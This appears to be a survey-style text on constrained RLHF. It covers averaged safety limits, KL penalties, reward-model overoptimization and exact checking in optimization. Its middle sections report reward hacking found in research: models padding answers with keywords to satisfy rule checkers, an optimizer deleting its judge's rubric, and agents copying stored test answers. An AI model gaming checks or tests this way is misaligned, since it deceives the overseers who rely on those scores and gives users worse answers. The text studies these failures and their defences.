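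Suppose a model gives three answers with costs of −4, −4 and +7. Their average is −1/3, so the model meets the limit of d = 0 even though one answer is harmful. If the program counts negative costs as zero, the average is 7/3 and the model exceeds the limit.

A negative cost means that an answer is unlikely to be harmful, not that it does any good that could make up for harm elsewhere. Dai and colleagues train the cost model so that 1/(1 + e^(−C)) estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. That probability is 1.8% at a cost of −4, 0.03% at −8 and 98% at +4. Lowering one answer's cost from −4 to −8 removes less than two percentage points of risk, but it lets another answer's cost rise from 0 to +4, which raises its probability of harm from 50% to 98%. Easy prompts have the same effect, since three more answers with a cost of −4 would let the harmful answer's cost rise from 7 to 20.

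Training can also favour answers that use this room. Because annotators rank helpfulness separately, an answer that complies with a harmful request can earn a higher reward than a refusal. The Lagrangian method scores each answer by R − λC, the reward minus the cost weighted by λ. Suppose complying raises the reward by 5 and the cost by 11, from −4 to 7. Training then favours complying whenever λ is below about 0.45, and λ doesn't rise while the average cost is within the limit.

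Raising d reduces the share of harmful answers that the limit allows, but it also restricts harmless ones. If harmless answers can have costs as low as −20 and harmful ones cost 5, the limit allows up to 80% of answers to be harmful with d = 0 and up to 40% with d = 10. It excludes harmful answers completely only at d = 20, when every answer must have the lowest possible cost.

These are worst cases, and the method did much better in practice. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The averaged limit doesn't account for the whole drop, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that worked to its training.

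### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces the average of C with the average of max(C, 0) and requires this new average to be zero. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero for every answer, so the requirement is equivalent to the original limit on every answer.

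RePO rewards harmless answers for helpfulness alone. For harmful answers, it also penalizes cost, with a weight that never decreases during training. The equivalence holds only if this weight can grow without bound. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other to keep training under control. The cap turns the constraint back into a soft penalty, though one that applies to each answer.

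They tested the difference on Alpaca-7B, the small chat model that Dai and colleagues had also used. They picked training prompts on which the model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. They trained it five times with each method. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still harmful under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The model had met the averaged limit from the start, so the limit put little pressure on the model to stop giving the remaining harmful answers.

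The researchers chose those prompts to show the effect. Their main comparison used the full training set from Dai and colleagues' project, where the average cost started above zero. The comparison also included SACPO, another method with an averaged limit. The cost model and GPT-4o judged safety on different prompts, and GPT-4o's prompts came mostly from collections designed to test safety.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
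|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met the averaged limit by a wide margin, yet the same cost model classified 23% of its answers as harmful. RePO reduced this to less than 9% without making the model less helpful.

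Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to the change in the constraint, but the training also differed in other ways. On Llama, the language model's learning rate was 2.5 times as high with RePO as with Safe RLHF. On Alpaca, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, instead of training their own under matching conditions. They also didn't try Safe RLHF on Llama with a stricter limit on the average, which might have closed part of the gap.

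### A confident statement about the average

A developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample, and a sample may look safer than the model really is. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train the model on the rest, and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost from its answers to the prompts they set aside:

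upper bound = m + t·s/√n

Here m is the sample's average cost, s is its standard deviation, n is the number of answers, and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is above the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Training uses a stricter limit so that the model is more likely to pass.

The program guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. This guarantee assumes that the test prompts are independent, that the sample average follows a normal distribution, and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers acknowledge that the last assumption can fail, for example when users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

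Even when all the assumptions hold, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If the pattern of −4, −4 and +7 repeats over 3,000 answers, the average is −0.33 and the standard deviation is about 5.2. At 90% confidence the upper bound is −0.21, so the model passes even though a third of its answers are harmful. With only the original three answers it would fail because the uncertainty would be too large, so more data makes the certificate easier to get without making the model safer.

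A cost of zero also means less in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from rankings, without safety labels. Adding the same number to every cost leaves the rankings unchanged, so training does not tie zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

In 30 trials with δ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. That is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Every trained model passed the safety test, so these trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe models. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 found the HC-RLHF model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model 55 times and less helpful 30 times, so there was no visible loss of helpfulness.

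### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Another approach compares all of a model's costs with those of a reference model, usually the same model before safety training. The developer sorts each model's answers from lowest to highest cost and checks that, at every rank, the new model's cost is no higher than the reference's. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If it holds, the new model is at least as safe by any measure that depends only on how the costs are distributed and never improves when a cost rises. Very harmless answers cannot make up for very harmful ones, because the condition must hold at every rank.

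Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a method called RAD on this idea, but it enforces a looser condition. RAD averages the improvements over all ranks, counting any rank where the new model is worse as zero, and requires the average to be at least 10. Suppose the reference has costs of −5, 0 and 5, and the new model has −35, 0 and 10. The improvements count as 30, 0 and 0, which average 10, so the new model meets the limit although its worst answer has become more harmful. The guarantee of lower risk therefore holds in full only if no rank gets worse. The researchers report that such deteriorations typically shrink toward zero as training converges.

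RAD can also give more weight to the worst answers. One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example with three answers, the average over the worst third is 7, so limiting that average to zero would catch the harmful answer. Answers within the chosen fraction can still offset each other. If the limit covers the worst tenth of 100 answers, nine at −1 can offset one at +9. A smaller fraction leaves less room for this, but its average is harder to estimate because the worst 1% of a batch of 128 is about one answer.

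The researchers compared seven versions of RAD with Safe RLHF on a model with 3 billion parameters. They gave Safe RLHF a strict average limit of −10, and 93% of its answers were safe according to the cost model. The RAD versions ranged from 88% to 97%, with CVaR the highest. Two of the seven had a smaller share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the researchers describe RAD as consistently safer.

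Three versions, including CVaR, were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four were about as helpful. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, although its worst answers had lower costs. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

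### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, take the opposite side from Safe RLHF in the dispute over fixed penalties. They keep λ constant and maximize

average reward − λ·max(0, average cost − d)

The penalty looks like RePO's, but here the program averages the costs before it discards negative values, so negative costs on some answers can offset positive costs on others. Pandit and colleagues state that the penalty enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because they expect that applying the limit to every answer would make training brittle.

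The problem is less severe than in Safe RLHF because their costs run from 0 to 1, so a harmless answer can offset only a limited amount of harm. They class an answer as unsafe if its cost is above 0.5. If the limit on average cost, d, were also 0.5, costs of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.99 would pass with an average of 0.34. But with a d of 0.05, at most a tenth of the answers could cost more than 0.5, since any more would push the average over the limit. When costs are never negative, limiting the average also limits how often serious violations occur.

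The certificate in the name is a theorem about the best solution, which training may not find. If the absolute value of the reward never exceeds Rmax and λ is at least Rmax/ε, that solution exceeds the average limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that the average reward is nonnegative. If it can be as low as −Rmax, λ has to be twice as large. The researchers used a moderate λ without calculating Rmax. When they raised λ to 30, their cost model classified every test answer as safe, but helpfulness fell sharply.

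They also replaced the cost model, so they tested the two changes separately and together. Human evaluators judged the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points, and the new cost model alone raised it by 11. Together they raised it by almost 30, so most of the improvement depended on the cost model.

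Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty to individual answers once the model is in use. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, and the program subtracts λ·max(0, cost − d) from each answer's reward and returns the one with the highest score. If at least one of the ten is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε, as measured by the cost model. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. Choosing among ten answers from a Safe RLHF model gave 49 safe answers and 44 that were both safe and helpful. The method takes more computation because the model writes ten answers for every one that a user sees.

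### Which harms can offset one another

Limits on averages remain popular partly because averages are easy to estimate. If costs have a standard deviation of 5.2, a sample of 3,000 answers gives the average cost to within about 0.2. By contrast, a developer would need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the averaged limit from Safe RLHF and estimates it from a few sampled answers per prompt.

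Limits on average cost also suit training, because a model's average cost is a sum of its answers' costs weighted by their probabilities. This makes the problem convex if the probabilities can vary freely. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this to avoid retraining the language model, so they only have to find one number, the Lagrange multiplier λ. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the best policy, so they can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, using a small set of prompts.

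The usual Lagrangian theory requires some policy to meet the limit with room to spare. The limit in RePO leaves no such room, because the average of max(C, 0) can't be less than zero. Peng and colleagues therefore don't expect the theory to apply, which is one reason they use a weight that only grows.

Sometimes the designer wants to limit the average itself. If a delivery firm has a weekly fuel budget, a short trip on Monday saves fuel for a long one on Tuesday. A developer with a computing budget can limit the average length of a model's answers for the same reason.

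A limit on the average is the intended constraint, and has no slack, when the designer cares only about the total and wouldn't mind if some of it moved from one case to another. This is true of a van's fuel use but not of the load on its axles, because running the van empty on Friday doesn't fix an axle that broke on Thursday. Nor is it true of harmful answers, because a more cautious reply to one user doesn't help someone harmed by the reply to another.

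Some harms add up, and good cases can't cancel them. Ten rude answers are worse than one, even if other people get polite ones. A limit on the average works here if the program first sets negative harm scores to zero, or counts the rude answers instead. But any limit above zero still permits some harmful answers. If a single one would be unacceptable, as with working instructions for a weapon, the program has to check each answer before the user receives it.

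## Learned reward models and the penalty for drifting

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of ordinary answers, and it has errors. Training then pushes the language model toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, which may be unlike any that people compared. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model learned to exploit this.

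Developers therefore want the language model to stay near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. They usually implement this as a soft penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective is then

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the model now gives. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty is β per nat.

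### A rare answer that the reward model overrates

At the optimum, an answer's reward minus β times its log ratio must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another would raise the total. It follows that

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all probabilities add up to 1

Suppose the starting model gives a particular bad answer once in 10,000 tries. The reward model overrates it by 5, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With β at 0.5, the bad answer's weight is 0.0001 × e¹⁰, or about 2.2, while the other answers together have a weight of 0.9999. The bad answer's new probability is 2.2/3.2, or about 69%.

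| β | Probability of the bad answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 99.998% |

With β at 0.5, the model moves 5.7 nats from its starting point. The penalty for this is 2.9, but the average reward rises by 3.4, so the move is a net gain. The penalty doesn't set a hard limit on drift, because a large enough error in the reward outweighs it. A bad answer with starting probability p makes up half of all answers once its reward reaches β × ln(1/p). This threshold is 4.6 for one answer in 10,000 and 10.4 for one in a billion, so making the answer 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the error needed.

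A hard cap on KL would limit only the total drift. With a cap of 1 nat, the bad answer could still make up about 15% of all answers.

Testing the reward model on ordinary answers may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with a starting probability of 49% each, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a starting probability of 2% and the lowest quality, but the highest reward. Reward and quality are positively correlated before training, yet training with a small β favours the worst answer.

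### Scores that rise while quality falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human ratings at every stage of training was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and tracked the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which they called the gold score.

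The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed these formulas, in which a and b are constants that differ between the two methods:

- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)
- choosing the best of n answers: d(a − b·d)

The second formula peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted it on choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

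Gao and colleagues normally trained without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can stop the model near the peak gold score but can't raise that peak. A developer without a gold score also doesn't know where the peak is.

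Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits these methods. The trained models tended to exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

### When extreme errors are too common

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. If the language model raises that probability to five in a million, its average reward increases by at least 5, while its KL divergence from the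 original model is less than 0.0001 nats. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require about 5 nats however high the threshold.

With heavy-tailed errors, a language model can therefore get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and giving answers that are no better on average. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training finds it. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average quality rise without limit.

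Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Independent, light-tailed errors don't explain them either, because the gold score would then keep rising with the reward, only more slowly. A more likely cause is that some errors are larger on the kinds of answers that training makes more common. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice.

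Heavy tails can still matter if reward models change. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) made rewards artificially heavy-tailed, and the gold reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty. Rényi penalties, which penalize multiplying a rare answer's probability by a huge factor more heavily than KL does, gave steadier results. In the example with errors above a million, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 3.3 nats and does not shrink as the threshold rises.

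### Larger and more accurate reward models

More data helps only slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

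Part of the reason is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws grows only with the square root of log N. Drifting further than about log M brings no extra gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the upper bound on the gain stops rising at a drift of 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 15.6 nats for 3 million. Ten times the data raises the maximum gain by about 8%. The square-root formula fitted the experiments well, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

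A larger reward model seems to help more. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using language models as reward models that compared two stories and chose the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold score as an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The gold score of a 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at 1,488 when it trained with a reward model of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model. On the usual Elo scale, this 231-point lead means winning about 79% of comparisons.

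A judge's accuracy poorly predicted how good a writer it would train. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered immediately trained writers with higher peak scores. Writers trained by the immediate judges also lost less after their peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later one with 82.3%.

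*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that accuracy can also mislead when a reward model's scores are too close together. It took a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly and shrank the differences between its scores. The ranking remained perfect, but language models learned less from it than from less accurate reward models, because good answers earned hardly more than bad ones.

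Raychev and colleagues also varied the training setting that serves as β. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. A stronger penalty evidently reduced quality more than it protected it, at least in these fairly short runs.

The gold judge limits what these results can establish. It is from the same model family as the smaller judges, answers immediately, and was trained on votes on human-written stories. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the peaks and preferred the writers trained with immediate judges in only 42. In one high-scoring run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, which human readers might well have disliked.

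The evidence suggests that larger reward models delay or raise the peak but don't remove it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows the decline, but each retraining helps less than the one before.

### Capping a reward where it stops tracking quality

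If quality peaks at a known reward, the developer can set the optimizer to target that reward instead of the highest possible one. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality.

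They first trained on each reward alone and noted the reward value at which quality peaked, which they call the proxy point. Because the two rewards influence each other, they also estimated the best pair of values jointly, and this pair worked better than the two separate peaks. Their best method swapped the usual roles of reward and penalty by minimizing the KL divergence while requiring each average reward to equal its proxy point. Lagrange multipliers enforced this requirement and could become negative, so training pushed a reward down if it had risen too far.

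This gave better quality than ordinary training with a KL penalty, and the quality held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Maximizing the rewards with a ceiling on each one also worked less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The method needs measurements of true quality to find the proxy points, so it can't replace human judgement where reward models are needed most. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted it to a learned reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative proxy point. The constraint also applies to the average reward, so it can be met even when a few answers are overrated.

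Capping each answer's reward avoids this. If the program in the earlier example capped rewards at 2, the bad answer's probability would be about 0.5% instead of 69%. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also rules out the failure with heavy tails. But the program then can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one if both exceed the cap.

### Answers that satisfy only the checker

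Users often attach rules to a request, such as a word limit or a list of words to include. A short program can check these rules exactly, without a fallible reward model, but it doesn't check whether the answer is good.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with these programs as its reward. Its score on IFEval, a test of such rules, rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted sections. The model responded by repeating the keywords in bold.

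Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model. An answer that met at least some of the rules gained a point if the reward model also scored it highly and lost half a point if not. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but undid much of the progress on following rules. The IFEval score fell back to 86.1, and on their own test of unfamiliar rules, the model kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points it had gained.

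The problem also affects leading models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three language models gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The panel gave this reply 2.00, but the checking program gave it full marks. Among the leading models tested, those that followed rules best tended to give worse answers.

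They then trained five small models on this kind of rule. The table shows the averages, with quality rated from 1 to 10.

| Training | Rules satisfied | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checking program only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

The training with only the checking program did include a KL penalty, but its β of 0.001 was too small to restrain the optimizer much. The reward ran from 0 to 1, so by the formula above, training could raise the probability of an answer that satisfied every rule, relative to one that satisfied none, by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰.

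CALIF, the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, uses the starting model to measure how likely an answer would be if the user had made the request without the rules. Keyword lists score low on this measure. If the reward kept rising with likelihood, the language model would repeat predictable phrases, so CALIF sets a range. The range runs from the likelihood of the starting model's answer to the request with the rules to the likelihood of its answer to the request without them. An answer within the range earns a small bonus if it satisfies any of the rules, an answer below the range earns only the usual reward, and an answer above it earns no reward.

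Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a rule conflicts with the request. If each word of a summary must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best summary will be poor. But a rule about five numbers doesn't prevent a full explanation. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checking program alone and by 0.28 with CALIF, so most of the loss was avoidable. But CALIF achieved less than half of the gain in rule-following, and some of the passes lost with it may have been legitimate.

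### Model judges with a list of criteria

Developers can also have a language model judge each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines exploitation as training that increases the bias term. For example, a judge might favour long answers or answers that praise themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

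*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers during training. A constant difference between the two judges' scores may only mean that one is stricter, but a growing difference suggests that the language model is fitting its answers to the judge it trains with. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this leaves the rubric's own defects in place, so it repairs the rubric before training instead.

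A loophole in a judge does little harm if the language model never comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which loopholes training will exploit from how often the judge wrongly accepts a pattern and how often the language model produces it before training. In the main runs, the researchers had first made the models produce certain patterns occasionally, yet training exploited only 14 of 462 patterns. Without this preparation, a model produced the relevant kind of answer only 5 times in 76,800 attempts, and no exploitation followed. These runs had no KL penalty, so rarity alone was enough to prevent exploitation for 300 training steps.

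### An optimizer that deleted its judge

Some systems improve the judge automatically as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one in which a language model rated code from 1 to 5 and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the surrounding program silently recorded a 3 for each missing rating. These 3s had an average error of 0.92 against the reference scores, compared with 0.96 for the original judge's ratings, so the system adopted the empty rubric.

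In another of Wahi's systems, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a contract-reviewing agent to make it fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, although the agent found defects no more accurately than before. Agents with file access also found and copied stored answers, scoring 100% on a test where the same agent scored 68.1% without that access.

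Four rounds of adding stricter definitions and extra checks to the judge's instructions did not raise its agreement with the reference scores, which stayed at or below 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

Wahi's remedy is to use mechanical checks that a language model can't overrule. Before any change takes effect, a program limits the number of edits and added examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged. A language model reviews only the changes that pass. The system then reruns the tests and undoes the change if the score has dropped. The tests include a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

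In about 50 rounds of optimization, these checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Wahi counts the deleted rubric among them, although, according to the same paper, only a human audit caught it. The evidence comes from Wahi's own systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and no controlled comparison of results with and without the checks. For 39 of the 54 code collections, the reference scores also came from a language model.

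The checks are best at catching changes that break the format or leak answers. Filling explanations with terms the judge scores highly raises the test score without breaking any mechanical rule, so only the reviewing language model can reject it. Wahi acknowledges that this reviewer has the same weaknesses as any other model judge. The optimizer also keeps a record of the reviewer's objections when it revises a rejected change, so its revisions can drift toward whatever the reviewer accepts.

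## Safety margins and exact checking

A designer can block exploitation by making sure the check accepts only solutions that satisfy the intended constraint. A safety margin tightens the enforced constraint, so that a solution that slightly violates it still satisfies the intended one. If a solver can exceed its limit by up to a gram, the delivery firm can give it a limit of 999.999 kg instead of 1,000 kg. An exact check keeps the limit at 1,000 kg and removes the error.

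### What a margin costs

The shadow price λ measures the loss from a margin as well as the gain from a tolerance. Tightening a limit by m lowers the best score by about λm. In a convex problem the loss is never smaller than this, because the shadow price never falls as the limit gets tighter. If the parcels have to stay whole, the loss increases in jumps as the margin grows.

| Margin | Best payment if parcels can be split | Best payment for whole parcels |
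|---|---|---|
| none | €492 | €480 |
| 1 kg | €491.52 | €420 |
| 100 kg | €444 | €420 |
| 101 kg | €443.52 | €300 |

The best load of whole parcels weighs exactly 1,000 kg, so a margin of one gram excludes it and costs €60. The planner can avoid this loss by setting the limit at 1,000.5 kg instead. Each parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, so no load weighs between 1,000 and 1,001 kg, and any error below half a kilogram does no harm.

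In circle packing, a safety margin barely lowers the score. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) includes an evolved program for packing 26 circles that shrinks them to leave gaps of 10⁻¹² at the walls and between neighbours. By the earlier tolerance formula, this lowers the sum of the radii by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The gap is still thousands of times larger than the rounding error of a single operation.

A margin has to cover the largest possible error, since an optimizer favours the candidates whose errors help most. The margin is therefore only as reliable as the bound on that error. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) calculates a constant of about 0.01517 in a lower bound on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, but claims only 0.015, about 1% less. The paper notes that this margin is large compared with ordinary rounding errors, but that a publication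 should still use interval arithmetic to prove the margin is large enough.

A safety margin is impractical when it is larger than the quantities it protects. In the wireless networks that D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner studied, a signal had to be 6 to 13 times as strong as the noise and interference. Adding the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ to this requirement would have raised that figure to about a thousand.

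### Equality constraints

A safety margin can move a solution inside the limit set by an inequality, but not by an equality such as g(x) = b, which allows only one value of g(x). A solver accepts values within a small tolerance of b, and tightening that tolerance reduces the error without removing it.

In 1968 John Littlewood asked how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart, so even a gap of a billionth means they do not touch. *Seven mutually touching infinite cylinders* (2013) turned the problem for seven cylinders into 20 equations with 20 unknowns. A numerical search found two approximate solutions after following 80 million of about 121 billion possible paths.

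The paper then proved that an exact solution lies close to each approximate one. For the equation x² = 2, for example, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more than 2. Because x² is continuous, an exact solution lies between 1.41 and 1.42. For systems of equations, the Krawczyk method takes a small box around the approximate solution and calculates where a correction step would send the points in it. If they all land inside the box, the box contains an exact solution.

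In *Mutually touching cylinders*, Kitamura, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that at most seven equal cylinders can all touch one another. They avoided rounding by reducing the geometry to plus and minus signs, one for each pair and each triple of cylinders. A program then showed in about a minute that no pattern of signs is possible for eight equal cylinders, or for eleven of any sizes.

### Fractions and intervals

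A floating-point check is inexact even when its tolerance is zero. For example, a program that checks whether two circles overlap rounds the distance between their centers before comparing it with the sum of their radii, so it can accept a minute overlap.

Rational arithmetic stores each number as a ratio of two whole numbers and never rounds. It can check a circle packing completely, because every floating-point coordinate is a fraction and the program can compare squared distances instead of taking square roots. But the numerators and denominators grow. Adding 1/3, 1/7 and 1/11 already gives 131/231, and a long calculation can produce numbers with thousands of digits.

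Exact checking can be quick when all the data are whole numbers. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) is about how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Its brute-force checker, which is separate from the search code, represents each point as a list of whole numbers and tests every pair of points. In dimension 38, some entries are around 10¹⁷, so their products need 128-bit integers.

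Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding error by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number, always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With three digits, a third lies between 0.333 and 0.334, so the sum of three thirds lies between 0.999 and 1.002. This proves that the total is below 1.01, but not that it is at most 1. More digits would not help, because the interval would always extend slightly above 1. Rational arithmetic stores a third as the fraction 1/3 and shows that the total is exactly 1. This matters in optimization because the best solution usually lies exactly at the limit of some constraints.

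Intervals are useful for numbers that are not fractions, such as the square root of 2. Since 1,414² is less than 2,000,000 and 1,415² is more, the square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. *A Counterexample to the Exact Eight-Point Angular-Energy Conjecture* (2026) includes a check that uses whole-number square roots in this way. The conjecture claimed that a particular arrangement of eight points maximizes a certain sum of angles. The counterexample's sum is about 79.5 and exceeds that arrangement's sum by only 0.0000017, which is close to the default tolerance of many solvers.

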